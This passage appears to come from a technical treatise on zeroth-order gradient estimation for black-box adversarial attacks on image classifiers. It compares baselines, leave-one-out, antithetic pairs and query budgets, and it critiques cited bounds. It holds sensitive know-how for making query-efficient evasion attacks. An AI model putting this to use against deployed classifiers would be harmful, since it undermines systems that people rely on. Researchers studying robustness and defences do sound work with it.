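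The offset and directional terms are equal when b differs from c by about σ‖a‖, which is 0.01 in this example. A baseline that is off by 0.1 removes 99.75% of the original offset term, but the remaining 307,200 is still a hundred times the directional term. When the baseline is off by 0.001, the offset term is only 1% of the directional term, so a more accurate baseline would barely lower the second moment.

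An accurate baseline matters more when σ is small, because the offset term grows as 1/σ² while the directional term doesn't change. With b = 0 and σ = 0.001, the offset in the example is 12.3 billion. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) compares the plain estimator with forward and central differences and finds that both differences have smaller errors and stay more stable as σ shrinks. This agrees with the formula, because both differences cancel the loss at the centre.

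Seung and colleagues measured the error of gradient estimates on three test functions with 1,000 inputs. They made 5,000 estimates at a fixed point, using four perturbations for each, and compared them with the true gradient. Adding a leave-one-out baseline lowered the mean squared error on all three functions. This supports the theory in a setting with nonlinear losses, but mean squared error combines the offset and directional terms, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the offset the baseline removed.

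### The three queries again

The earlier hand calculation used f = 5 + 3x₁ − x₂ at the origin with σ = 0.1. Its true gradient is (3, −1), and the plain estimate was (35, 33.7). The loss at the centre is 5, so let b = 5:

| Direction u | Loss | Loss − 5 | (Loss − 5) × u/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5.3 | 0.3 | (3, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 4.9 | −0.1 | (0, −1) |
| (1, 1) | 5.2 | 0.2 | (2, 2) |

The terms sum to (5, 1), so the estimate is (1.67, 0.33). Its distance from the true gradient has fallen from 47 to 1.9. This roughly matches the formula, which gives a typical error for three random directions of 41 without the baseline and 3.2 with it.

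The second entry still has the wrong sign because of the third query. The loss rose by 0.2 along (1, 1), and the estimator credits that rise equally to both inputs, although the first input raised the loss and the second lowered it. This error is directional noise, which would be present even if the loss at the centre were zero.

In this example, the baseline doesn't help an attacker who uses only the signs of the estimate. Both estimates have two positive entries, so they lead to the same step and the same 0.02 drop in the loss. If the attacker steps along the estimate itself, the corrected direction lowers the loss nearly twice as much as the original for a step of the same length.

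### Curved losses

If the loss curves within the cloud, f(x) is no longer the best baseline. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives, so that h = c + σ(a·u) + ½σ²uᵀHu. Substituting this into the formula for b* gives

b* = c + ½σ² tr(H)(1 + 2/d),

where tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives along the d axes. The average loss over the cloud is c + ½σ² tr(H), which is almost the same number.

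Suppose that each of the 3,072 second derivatives is 1 and σ is again 0.01. The best baseline, b*, is then 0.154 above f(x), the loss at the centre. Subtracting f(x) instead of b* adds about 726,000 to the second moment, over 200 times the directional term. Subtracting the average loss, which differs from b* by only 0.0001, adds 0.3. This example is extreme, because the curvature is strong compared with a gradient of length 1. But small second derivatives can add up over thousands of inputs, so f(x) can be a poor baseline even when the loss looks nearly straight along any single axis.

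### When the loss is close to zero

For the linear loss, R² simplifies to

R² = c² / (c² + σ²‖a‖²(1 + 2/d)).

It depends on the size of the loss compared with σ‖a‖, the spread of losses in the cloud. As c approaches zero, so does R². With d = 3,072, σ = 0.01 and a gradient of length 1, the second moment of a one-query estimate behaves as follows:

| Loss at the centre, c | No baseline | Perfect baseline | R² |
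|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 122,883,074 | 3,074 | 0.999975 |
| 0.1 | 310,274 | 3,074 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 6,146 | 3,074 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 3,105 | 3,074 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 3,074 | 3,074 | 0 |

The estimate with a perfect baseline has the same noise in every row, while the estimate without one becomes less noisy from row to row until the two match.

A margin loss passes through zero at the decision boundary, where the target class ties with the highest-scoring other class, so subtracting a baseline helps little there. Cross-entropy doesn't vanish at the boundary (it was still about 5.1 when the bagel attack succeeded), so an attacker using it needs a baseline as much at the end of the attack as at the start. A good baseline removes this extra noise, so the noise doesn't make cross-entropy a worse loss than the margin. However, testers who measure a baseline's benefit near the boundary can get opposite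 results depending on which loss they use.

The region where the benefit disappears is narrow if σ is small. In the example above, R² is already 0.9 when the margin is 0.03, and an attack that starts from a margin of 12 and stops as soon as it succeeds spends very little of its time at smaller margins. Attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, however, may take many steps along the boundary. A larger σ also widens the region. With σ = 0.3, R² is only 0.5 at a margin of 0.3.

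Chen and colleagues set a minimum for their loss, which changes the calculation slightly. If the margin can't go below zero, about half of the queries at the boundary return exactly zero and the rest return positive values. The average is then positive instead of zero, and a perfect baseline removes about 1/π, or 32%, of the second moment.

Transforming the loss can change R² much more. For their CIFAR-10 attack, Jang and colleagues take the quantity they want to maximise, y, which is roughly the negative of the margin minus a penalty for the size of the perturbation. They then use

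h = (y + 10,000)¹⁰ e^(0.03y).

At y = 0, h is 10⁴⁰, so it doesn't vanish at the boundary as the margin does. R² depends on how large h is compared with its slope. Near y = 0, h grows by 3.1% for each unit of y, so its value is about 32 times its slope. Without a baseline, the transformed objective is therefore as noisy, relative to its gradient, as a plain loss of 32 would be. A baseline can remove much of this noise even at the boundary, but most of the noise it removes was introduced by the transform.

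For the patient data, the constants are 1,000 instead of 10,000 and 5 instead of 0.03. The value of h at y = 0 is then only 0.2 times its slope, so the same baseline has far less offset to remove near the boundary.

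## Choosing a baseline at a fixed number of queries

The best baseline is close to the average loss over the cloud of perturbed inputs. An attacker doesn't know this average, so a good baseline has to come from queries, and a query that only improves the baseline doesn't probe a new direction. To compare baselines fairly, we therefore fix the number of queries in a step, Q, and let the number of directions, N, depend on the method. Five options are common:

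| Option | What the attacker subtracts from each loss | Queries for N directions | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | Nothing | N | The noise grows with the size of the loss |
| Centre value | The loss at the unperturbed input, f(x) | N + 1 | f(x) misses the average loss if the loss curves |
| Batch mean | The average of all N losses | N | The estimate is too short, and zero if N = 1 |
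| Leave-one-out | The average of the other N − 1 losses | N | The baseline is inaccurate if N is very small |
| Antithetic pairs | The loss at the opposite point | 2N | Each direction costs two queries |

With no baseline, every query probes a new direction, but the offset noise usually outweighs this advantage by a factor of many thousands. The other four options all cancel the loss at the centre when the loss is linear. They differ in how many directions they can probe with Q queries and in how they behave when the loss is curved.

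### The batch mean and leave-one-out

Let hᵢ be the loss of query i and h̄ the average of all N losses. The other N − 1 losses add up to Nh̄ − hᵢ, so the leave-one-out baseline is

bᵢ = (Nh̄ − hᵢ)/(N − 1).

Subtracting it from hᵢ gives

hᵢ − bᵢ = (N/(N − 1)) (hᵢ − h̄).

Every leave-one-out difference is N/(N − 1) times the corresponding batch-mean difference. The batch-mean estimate therefore points in exactly the same direction as the leave-one-out estimate and is (N − 1)/N times as long. To turn one into the other, the attacker computes a single average and divides the final sum by N − 1 instead of N:

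g = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (hᵢ − h̄) uᵢ/σ.

Han and Hu point out that the same identity makes RLOO, which uses the leave-one-out baseline, practically equivalent to Dr. GRPO, which uses the batch mean. Both are methods for training language models.

The batch-mean estimate is 2% shorter than the leave-one-out estimate with 50 queries and half as long with two. An attack that keeps only the sign of each entry takes the same step with either estimate. The difference in length can still distort a comparison. In high dimension with 30 queries, the batch-mean estimate has a mean squared error about 6.6% lower, because shortening a vector that is nearly all noise brings it closer to the true gradient. This lower error isn't a real advantage, since a slightly smaller step size has the same effect on the attack.

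The three-query example uses σ = 0.1 and the loss f = 5 + 3x₁ − x₂, whose true gradient is (3, −1).

| Direction u | Loss | Average of the other two | Difference | Difference × u/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5.3 | 5.05 | 0.25 | (2.5, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 4.9 | 5.25 | −0.35 | (0, −3.5) |
| (1, 1) | 5.2 | 5.10 | 0.10 | (1, 1) |

The terms sum to (3.5, −2.5), so the estimate is (1.17, −0.83). Using the batch mean as the baseline gives two-thirds of that, (0.78, −0.56). Both signs are now correct, and a step of 0.01 against each sign lowers the loss by the full 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the earlier estimates.

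This improvement is partly luck. The centre-value estimate of (1.67, 0.33) had the wrong sign in its second component, but it used a fourth query for f(x). An attacker limited to three queries could have queried f(x) and only the first two directions, which gives (1.5, −0.5), half the true gradient. To rank the methods, we need to compare their average behaviour over random directions.

Jang and colleagues use a weighted version of leave-one-out that aims at the optimal baseline b* instead of the plain average. With Sⱼ the score of query j, their baseline for query k is

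bₖ = Σ hⱼ‖Sⱼ‖² / (Σ ‖Sⱼ‖² + λ),

where both sums leave out query k and λ is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. A large λ would pull the baseline towards zero, but the value in their theorem, (N − 1) to the power −1/8, is only 0.66 for 30 queries. With 3,072 inputs and σ = 0.01, the sum beside it is about 890 million. Their weighting hardly matters for images either, because b* and the plain average nearly coincide there.

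Their theorem bounds the penalty for estimating the baseline by a term that shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving that term would take sixteen times as many queries. This bound is far too pessimistic for a nearly linear loss, where the extra variance is only 1/(N − 1) of the directional noise, or 3.4% for 30 queries, as the derivation below shows.

### Antithetic pairs

An antithetic pair consists of queries at x + σu and x − σu. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* gives "mirrored sampling" as another name for the technique. With N pairs the estimate is

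g = (1/N) Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ/(2σ).

Subtracting the same number from both losses in an antithetic pair doesn't change the gradient estimate, so a constant baseline doesn't help an attack that already uses such pairs, like the one by Ilyas and colleagues with 25 pairs per step. Adding a leave-one-out baseline can even bias the estimate. In that attack, the baseline for each query would average the other 49 losses, including the loss at the mirrored point, which depends on the query's direction. This makes the estimate too large by a factor of 50/49. With a single pair, the factor is 2.

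Antithetic sampling can also be used outside gradient estimation, to average a function over random draws. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) splits the function into an odd part, which changes sign when the draw does, and an even part, which doesn't. Pairing each draw with its negative removes the variance of the odd part but increases that of the even part, so in the worst case the variance is twice that of the same number of independent draws.

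A gradient estimate averages the loss multiplied by the direction u, which makes the even part of the loss odd and the odd part even. A constant loss times u is odd, so antithetic pairing removes it completely. A linear loss times u is even because both factors change sign together, so both members of a pair contribute the same value. A linear loss with a known baseline is therefore the worst case for antithetic pairs.

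### Equal queries on a linear loss

Suppose the answers are exact and the loss is h = c + σ(a·u), where a is the true gradient. If the attacker subtracts c exactly, each direction contributes (a·u)u, which has variance (d + 1)‖a‖².

**Centre value.** One of the Q queries goes to f(x) = c. The other Q − 1 probe independent directions, so the variance is

(d + 1)‖a‖²/(Q − 1).

**Leave-one-out.** All Q queries probe directions. With c as the baseline, the variance would be (d + 1)‖a‖²/Q, but the leave-one-out baseline misses c by σ times the average of Q − 1 random slopes. The mean square of this gap is σ²‖a‖²/(Q − 1). By the formula for the offset term, the gap adds d‖a‖²/(Q − 1) to the variance of each contribution, or d‖a‖²/(Q(Q − 1)) after averaging. The contributions are also slightly correlated, because each query's loss enters the baselines of the others, and this adds a further ‖a‖²/(Q(Q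 − 1)). The total is

(d + 1)‖a‖²/Q + (d + 1)‖a‖²/(Q(Q − 1)) = (d + 1)‖a‖²/(Q − 1).

**Antithetic pairs.** Each pair gives exactly (a·u)u, but Q queries make only Q/2 pairs. The variance is

2(d + 1)‖a‖²/Q.

In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove a more general version of the leave-one-out and antithetic results that also covers random directions with a matrix structure.

The centre-value and leave-one-out baselines give exactly the same variance, because estimating the baseline from the same queries raises the variance as much as using one query to measure the centre value. For Gaussian directions, the two gradient estimates also have the same probability distribution. The leave-one-out estimate is the sample covariance between directions and losses, divided by σ, and a sample covariance from Q Gaussian draws has the same distribution as one from Q − 1 draws with a known mean.

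Antithetic pairs have 2(Q − 1)/Q times the variance of the other two methods. The ratio is 1 with two queries, 1.5 with four and 1.96 with fifty. If the loss were linear over the cloud, Ilyas and colleagues could have used their 50 queries on 50 separate directions and cut the variance of their estimates by 49%.

Choromanski, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization*, make the same comparison for four evaluations of a linear function. Using one evaluation for the centre value leaves three for separate directions, while antithetic pairing covers only two directions, so the centre value gives the smaller error. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* reports that the antithetic form has lower variance for quadratic functions. That can be true for a fixed number of directions, but each antithetic direction uses two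 queries. With equal queries, the other methods do better on a quadratic that is nearly linear over the cloud.

### How curvature breaks the tie

If the loss is curved, the loss at the centre differs from the average loss by about ½σ² tr(H), where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Sampling more directions doesn't reduce this gap. The leave-one-out baseline estimates the average directly, so its error shrinks as the number of queries grows.

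In high dimension all directions have nearly the same length, so the noise depends mainly on the typical size of the numbers that multiply them. Let V₁ be the variance of the odd part of the loss over the cloud, and V₂ the variance of its even part. For a quadratic loss, V₁ = σ²‖a‖² comes from the slope and V₂ = ½σ⁴‖H‖² from the curvature, where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared entries of H. The variances are then approximately

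- centre value: (d/σ²) (V₁ + V₂ + ¼σ⁴ tr(H)²)/(Q − 1)
- leave-one-out: (d/σ²) (V₁ + V₂)/(Q − 1)
- antithetic pairs: (d/σ²) 2V₁/Q

Curvature therefore breaks the tie in favour of leave-one-out. The earlier CIFAR-10 example (a loss of 2, σ = 0.01 and a gradient of length 1) shows by how much. In its curved version, every second derivative along an axis is 1 and the mixed ones are zero. With 30 queries, the variances are:

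| Option | Linear loss | Curved loss |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 4,096,102 | 4,749,864 |
| Centre value | 106 | 25,147 |
| Leave-one-out | 106 | 122 |
| Antithetic pairs | 205 | 205 |

Subtracting the centre value removes more than 99% of the variance that the estimator has without a baseline, but it leaves about 200 times as much variance as leave-one-out does. A smaller σ would help, but the gap contributes less variance than the slope only when σ is below 2‖a‖/|tr(H)|, which is 0.00065 here. At σ = 0.001, the radius that Ilyas and colleagues used, the gap would still contribute more than twice as much variance as the slope.

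The gap depends on the sum of the second derivatives, so upward curvature along some axes can cancel downward curvature along others. Attackers who use cross-entropy can't count on this cancellation. Between its kinks, a network built from piecewise-linear units has class scores that are linear in the input, and cross-entropy is a convex function of those scores, so the loss has no negative curvature in any direction.

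### What antithetic pairs gain

Antithetic pairs cancel every even-order term of the loss, including the constant and the quadratic term. For a quadratic loss, half the difference between the two losses, divided by σ, is exactly the slope along u regardless of curvature, which is why the antithetic entry in the table doesn't change.

In an extreme case from Choromanski and colleagues, the gradient is zero at the minimum of f(x) = ‖x‖², and every antithetic pair gives exactly zero, while a two-query forward difference almost never does. Leave-one-out isn't exact there either, but in 3,072 dimensions with many queries its variance is about 1,500 times smaller than with the centre value as the baseline. Choromanski and colleagues conclude that neither antithetic pairs nor the centre value is always better.

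Between leave-one-out and antithetic pairs, the choice depends on whether the slope or the curvature causes more of the variation in the loss. Pairing wins roughly when V₂ exceeds V₁, which for a quadratic means that

½σ²‖H‖² > ‖a‖².

In the curved example, leave-one-out does better than antithetic pairs when the gradient has length 1. Antithetic pairs would do better if the length fell below about 0.39, or if it stayed at 1 and σ rose above about 0.026. Antithetic pairs are therefore most useful near flat points and with wide search distributions.

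An attacker who already uses pairs can check this condition without extra queries. For each pair, half the difference of the losses is the odd part and half their sum is the even part. If the even part varies more from pair to pair than the odd part, pairing is the better choice. Otherwise, separate directions with a leave-one-out baseline should give less noise. The comparison is noisy with only a few pairs, so it makes sense to pool it over several steps.

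A kink in the loss also gives it an even part. Chen and colleagues' margin loss can't fall below zero, so at the decision boundary it is flat on one side and sloped on the other. If the slope is constant on the sloped side, the leave-one-out baseline gives about 68% of the variance of antithetic pairs with the same number of queries, compared with about 50% for a linear loss. Using the loss at the centre as the baseline does no better than pairing, because that loss is zero at the boundary.

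Cancelling even-order terms doesn't reduce the smoothing bias. *Stochastic Variational Optimization* (2018) expands the estimator term by term and finds that the antithetic version has the same bias as the plain one. It also states that the antithetic variance goes to zero as σ does. For a linear loss, this can't be right unless the gradient a is zero, because the variance is 2(d + 1)‖a‖²/Q, which doesn't depend on σ.

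### Averaging losses from earlier steps

An attacker can also take the baseline from earlier steps. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* proposes keeping the directions and losses from the most recent steps in a buffer. If the buffer holds n pairs of a direction u and a loss y, the averaged baseline is

b = (1/n) Σ y,

and the gradient estimate is

g = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (y − b) u/σ.

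If the buffer holds only the current step's queries, this estimate equals the leave-one-out estimate, because dividing by n − 1 corrects the shrinkage caused by subtracting the batch mean. With a longer buffer, the attacker can form an estimate from one new query per step, which leave-one-out alone doesn't allow.

Reusing old queries biases the gradient estimate. Those queries measured slopes around earlier inputs, so the estimate approximates an average of recent gradients instead of the current one. Qiu and colleagues bound this bias.

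The other drawback is that a single baseline doesn't fit steps with different losses. If the buffer covers two steps with the same number of queries and the loss fell by 0.02 between them, the shared average differs from each step's own average by 0.01. In the linear CIFAR-10 example, that gap adds as much offset noise as there is directional noise, which cancels the benefit of having twice as many queries. If the loss fell by 0.1, the offset noise would be 25 times the directional noise. Qiu and colleagues' error bound includes a term for this mismatch that grows with the square of the step size divided by σ.

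For directions on the unit sphere, the best single baseline is provably the average of the smoothed losses at the stored steps. But an attacker can use a separate baseline for each step. Subtracting each step's average loss from the losses stored at that step would remove most of the mismatch without new queries, although the bias from old gradients would remain.

### A test on language-model weights

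Kaya and Hashemi compared a leave-one-out baseline with antithetic pairs in EGGROLL, a method by Sarkar and colleagues that uses the same estimator to fine-tune language models without backpropagation. EGGROLL randomly perturbs the model's weights, scores each perturbed model on a task, and moves the weights towards the perturbations that scored well. The weights take the place of the pixels, and the method increases a reward instead of lowering a loss. To save memory and computation, it often builds the perturbation of each weight matrix from two random vectors, which gives a rank-one matrix. The released version uses antithetic pairs, which Kaya and Hashemi replaced with single evaluations and a leave-one-out baseline.

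They first measured the error of the estimates on two small blocks of weights from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The percentages show how the mean squared error of leave-one-out compares with that of N antithetic pairs:

| Antithetic pairs, N | Leave-one-out, N directions | Leave-one-out, 2N directions (equal evaluations) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | +5.2% | −49.1% |
| 32 | +2.5% | −49.0% |
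| 64 | +1.2% | −50.1% |
| 128 | +0.8% | −49.5% |

These results closely match the theory for a linear loss. For rank-one perturbations of a 16 × 16 block, Kaya and Hashemi's formula predicts increases of 5.3%, 2.6%, 1.3% and 0.6% with the same number of directions, and reductions of 48.7% to 49.8% with the same number of evaluations. The match suggests that curvature contributed little at the radii they tested. An image classifier attacked with a larger σ may behave differently.

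The lower error hardly affected the final results. Kaya and Hashemi trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics, a number puzzle and next-word prediction. They tested fourteen combinations of model and task, with five paired runs for each. When both methods used the same number of evaluations, thirteen of the fourteen differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was a gain of 0.60 percentage points for the 14-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems (p = 0.0459). One result that close to the 0.05 threshold is weak evidence when there are fourteen tests. The average result was slightly worse with leave-one-out in ten of the fourteen settings.

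The step size may explain much of this. Kaya and Hashemi kept EGGROLL's learning rate for both methods. The harm from noise grows with the square of the step size, so if the steps were already small, halving the variance would help little. A less noisy estimate helps mainly by allowing larger steps, which this comparison didn't include.

EGGROLL also divides the scores by their standard deviation, as many implementations do. Within one step, this changes the update's length but not its direction. Over many steps, the division can slightly change the average direction, because the standard deviation comes from the same random evaluations. With 128 directions, Kaya and Hashemi measured a cosine of 0.9997 between the average updates with and without the division. For an attacker, the change in length matters more. On a nearly linear loss, the standard deviation is proportional to the gradient's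 length, so after the division the steps no longer shrink when the gradient does.

Leave-one-out did much better when both methods had the same running time. For this comparison, Kaya and Hashemi kept the number of directions the same, so each leave-one-out update needed half as many evaluations, and they used the time saved for more updates. Leave-one-out was significantly better in eleven of the fourteen settings when each was tested individually, and in nine after correction for multiple testing. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% accuracy with leave-one-out, after an average of 523 updates, compared with 44.7% after 200 updates with the other method.

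Those 523 updates took the same time as the 200 antithetic ones but used about 31% more evaluations. In the other mathematics and puzzle settings, the excess ranged from 11% to 35%. An attacker with a fixed query budget wouldn't have these extra evaluations. The next-word-prediction runs are more informative for such an attacker because leave-one-out used 15% to 18% fewer evaluations in them. Its prediction loss was still 0.6% to 2.2% lower, although only the largest difference remained significant after correction. At an unchanged step size, the queries that leave-one-out saves seem more useful for extra steps than for extra directions in each step.

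## Setting the number of samples per step

A good baseline removes the offset noise but leaves the directional noise, which an attacker can reduce by averaging over more directions. Each direction requires at least one query, so the attacker has to choose how many directions, N, to average over before each step.

### How well the estimate points uphill

The alignment of an estimate is the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Take a loss that is linear over the cloud of perturbed inputs, with gradient a, and a perfect baseline. The estimate is then

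g = (1/N) Σ (a·uᵢ)uᵢ.

The component of g along a averages ‖a‖, because (a·u)² averages ‖a‖². The squared length of g averages ‖a‖² plus the variance, which makes ‖a‖²(1 + (d + 1)/N). Dividing the component by the typical length gives

alignment ≈ 1/√(1 + (d + 1)/N).

| Directions, N | d = 42 (patient data) | d = 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | d = 268,203 (Inception-v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.018 | 0.0019 |
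| 10 | 0.43 | 0.057 | 0.0061 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.19 |

The formula divides one average by another, so it is approximate. For a single direction, the average cosine is about a fifth lower than the formula gives, but with ten or more directions the error is small. N in the formula is the number of queries minus one with a leave-one-out baseline, and half the number of queries with antithetic pairs.

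When N is much smaller than d, the alignment is close to √(N/d), so doubling the alignment takes four times as many directions. An alignment of 0.5 takes about d/3 directions, which is 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 image and 89,400 for an Inception-v3 image.

A short step along the estimate lowers the loss by a fraction of what an equally long step along the true gradient would, and that fraction equals the alignment. The same fraction applies to attacks that keep only the signs of the estimate, provided the entries of the gradient are distributed roughly normally. The 25 antithetic pairs that Ilyas and colleagues used on Inception-v3 give an alignment of about 0.0097, so about 50.3% of the signs are correct. Their attack still succeeded on 99.2% of the images, so a poorly aligned estimate can be good enough if the attacker takes enough steps.

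### Many rough steps or a few accurate ones

On a linear loss with a known baseline, the number of samples per step makes no difference if the step size scales with it. Suppose one attacker takes 50 steps of size η, each along a single direction, and another averages the same 50 directions and takes one step of size 50η. Both add up the same 50 terms, so they end at the same point. On real losses, the number of samples per step matters because the gradient changes as the attacker moves and because estimating the baseline also takes queries.

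The earlier guarantee for one step accounts for the changing gradient. At the best step size, the loss falls by at least ‖∇F‖⁴/(2LM), where M is the second moment of the estimate and L limits how fast the gradient changes. With a perfect baseline, M is ‖∇F‖²(1 + (d + 1)/N). Dividing the guaranteed decrease by N gives the decrease per query:

‖∇F‖²/(2L(N + d + 1)).

For d = 3,072, raising N from 1 to 50 lowers progress per query by 1.6%. Raising it to 1,000 lowers progress by 25%, and to 3,073 by half. Averaging a few dozen directions therefore barely reduces progress per query, but doesn't improve it either.

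A leave-one-out baseline changes the answer for small N, because N queries then give the accuracy of only N − 1 directions. The guaranteed decrease per query becomes

‖∇F‖²(N − 1)/(2LN(N + d)),

which is largest at N = 1 + √(d + 1). That is about 8 queries for the patient data, 56 for CIFAR-10 and 519 for Inception-v3. The peak is very flat. For CIFAR-10, 10 queries per step give 93% of the best value and 500 give 89%, although 2 give only 52%. By this measure, the 30 queries per step that Jang and colleagues used are 99% as efficient as the best choice for CIFAR-10 and 77% as efficient for the patient data.

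I would treat √d as a starting point, since the calculation assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the cloud and that the attacker adjusts the step size to N. The best step length is ‖∇F‖/L times the alignment, so when N is well below d, an attacker who cuts N to a quarter should halve the step length. A comparison that varies N at a fixed step length partly measures how well that length suits each N. With a fixed step length s, a decrease is guaranteed only when the alignment exceeds Ls/(2‖∇F‖), so longer steps need more directions.

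Waiting time can also justify a larger N. An attacker can send all the queries in a step at once because they don't depend on one another, but each new step has to wait for the previous step's answers. *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) counts these rounds of queries separately from the queries themselves. The algorithm it analyses makes 2md queries per round, where m is a whole number. Even with m = 1, this is 6,144 queries per round for a CIFAR-10 image, which makes sense only if rounds are much more limited than queries.

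### The cost of dimension

Combining the answers better could not raise these alignments by much. If the attacker knows nothing about the direction of the gradient, measuring N slopes gives only the part of the gradient that lies in the span of the N directions tested. On average, that part holds N/d of the gradient's squared length, so no method can have an average alignment above √(N/d). For 50 directions in 3,072 dimensions, the limit is 0.128, and plain averaging reaches about 0.127. The gap widens noticeably only when N is a large fraction of d. At 1,000 directions, the limit is 0.57 and averaging reaches 0.50.

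Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved that whole optimisation runs also pay for dimension. They considered convex functions on a ball whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. In each of k iterations, the method draws a random data sample and evaluates the loss on that sample at one or more points. Ignoring constants, these are the smallest errors that any method can guarantee for the whole class:

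| Information per iteration | Error after k iterations | Iterations for error ε | d = 3,072, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of the sampled loss | 1/√k | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Two evaluations | √(d/k) | d/ε² | 307,200 |
| One evaluation | d/√k | d²/ε² | 944 million |

A second evaluation per iteration lets the method subtract the sample's own loss level. Further evaluations help only in proportion to their number. With m ≥ 2 evaluations per iteration over k iterations, the error is √(d/(mk)), so only the total mk matters. This agrees with the linear example, where the way the attacker divided the queries among steps made no difference.

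The result doesn't imply that every attack needs at least d queries, because it describes the hardest functions in the class, and a classifier's loss isn't generally convex in its input. An attacker also only has to lower the loss until the classifier makes the desired mistake, which may happen long before the loss reaches its minimum. The median attack by Ilyas and colleagues took 11,550 queries, about 4% of the number of input entries.

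An attacker can also avoid the factor of d if the solution has few nonzero entries. De Vazelhes and colleagues (2022), in *Zeroth-Order Hard-Thresholding*, searched for such solutions by setting all but the k largest entries to zero after every step. If the best solution has k* nonzero entries and the random directions change every input, their theory requires 2(2k + k* + 2) directions per step, regardless of d. In an experiment with 2,014 directions per step, the curves for different dimensions coincided. If each random direction changes only a fixed number of entries, the required number of directions grows with d again.

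For noisy query answers, *Gradient-free stochastic optimization of derivatives under strong convexity* (2026) proves that its method's error falls with the number of queries as fast as any method's can, but leaves open whether the error's dependence on d is the best possible.

### A guarantee for leave-one-out

Jang and colleagues prove a guarantee for their leave-one-out estimator that includes the sample count, which they call B. Let g* be the largest value of the transformed loss, and let C be the smallest average R² along the run, where R² is the fraction of the second moment that a perfect baseline removes. For a Gaussian search distribution, they bound the second moment by

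((1 − R²)g*² + O(B^(−1/4))) d/σ².

Their bound without a baseline is g*²d/σ². The remainder, O(B^(−1/4)), covers the cost of estimating the baseline from a finite number of queries. If

B = Ω(16/(C·g*²)⁴),

meaning at least some constant times that expression, the remainder uses up no more than half of the saving. The bound is then (1 − C/2)g*²d/σ².

With g* = 1 and the hidden constant set to 1, the condition requires 256 samples at C = 0.5 and 160,000 at C = 0.1. The 30 samples in their attacks would satisfy it only if C were above about 0.85.

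These numbers shouldn't guide the choice of B, because they depend on the units of the loss. Doubling every transformed loss doubles g* and divides the required B by 256, even though halving the step size would undo the doubling. In the CIFAR-10 attack g* is around 10⁴⁰, so with the constant set to 1, the condition would hold for any B. The hidden constant has to grow with the losses to prevent this. It can depend on the losses in the lemma behind the theorem, but it is called a numerical constant in the theorem's proof. The lemma's proof also drops a factor proportional to the loss from two terms of the remainder, which is valid only if that factor is at most 1.

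The bound is also loose in ways that matter for choosing B. Its first step replaces the second moment of the average of B contributions with that of a single contribution, which ignores the benefit of averaging. In the linear CIFAR-10 example with a gradient of length 1 and a perfect baseline, a single contribution has a second moment of 3,074, while the average of 30 contributions has a second moment of about 103. The bound without a baseline uses the same step, so comparing the two bounds gives some information about the baseline but none about the value of more samples. Even at C = 1, the guarantee only halves the bound, whereas a perfect baseline in that example reduces the actual second moment by a factor of 40,000.

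The algorithm also computes the baseline from sums over the other samples, while the proof treats those sums as averages. This changes only how much the small constant λ in the denominator pulls the baseline towards zero, which is negligible for images either way. The proof's bound on the baseline's error is very loose, however, because it replaces the whole denominator with λ. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.01, this inflates some terms of the remainder by a factor of more than 10¹⁵. If the loss is nearly linear, the exact leave-one-out variance is a far better guide than this bound.

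### Reusing queries from earlier steps

Qiu and colleagues' buffer of recent queries also lets an attacker average over more directions without making more queries. If the buffer covers m steps of N queries each, the estimate has about as much directional noise as one made from mN directions. For a CIFAR-10 image with N = 50 and m = 6, this would raise the alignment from 0.13 to 0.30 if the gradient stayed the same.

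The gradient doesn't stay the same, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimate averages to

(1/m) (∇F(x₁) + … + ∇F(xₘ)),

where x₁ to xₘ are the centres of the last m steps. The estimate therefore lags behind the attacker. On the loss f(x) = x²/2, whose slope is x, suppose that the attacker moves 0.1 downhill per step. With m = 6, the average slope in the buffer is 0.25 too large. At the minimum, where the slope is zero, the attacker would still see a slope of 0.25 and overshoot.

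Their second theorem bounds the mean squared error by the sum of a variance term proportional to 1/(mNσ²) and a squared bias term that grows with the buffer length m and with the square of the step size. The best buffer length is therefore larger when the step size is smaller.

The theorem describes this trade-off correctly but understates both the variance and the bias. The variance term seems not to depend on dimension because the proof uses unit-length directions but omits the usual factor of d from the estimator. Restoring that factor multiplies the variance by d², which for a linear loss gives the familiar dℓ²/(mN), where ℓ is the length of the gradient. For the bias, the proof bounds the squared distance between two centres by the sum of the squared lengths of the steps between them. This is roughly right for perpendicular steps, but steps that share most of their queries tend to point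 the same way. If six successive centres are evenly spaced along a straight line, their average squared distance from the latest is 3.7 times the proof's bound.

Apart from the baseline, reuse averages the last m gradient estimates. Momentum, which many optimisers already use, does nearly the same but gives older estimates less weight. So reuse should help less when the optimiser already smooths its steps well. Qiu and colleagues used two such optimisers to attack a classifier of MNIST handwritten digits. Over five runs, reuse lowered the average number of iterations from 3,260 to 1,100 with ZO-AdaMM, but only from 1,240 to 856 with R-AdaZO, which makes fuller use of past estimates. Qiu and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the smaller gain.

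### One perturbation for many images

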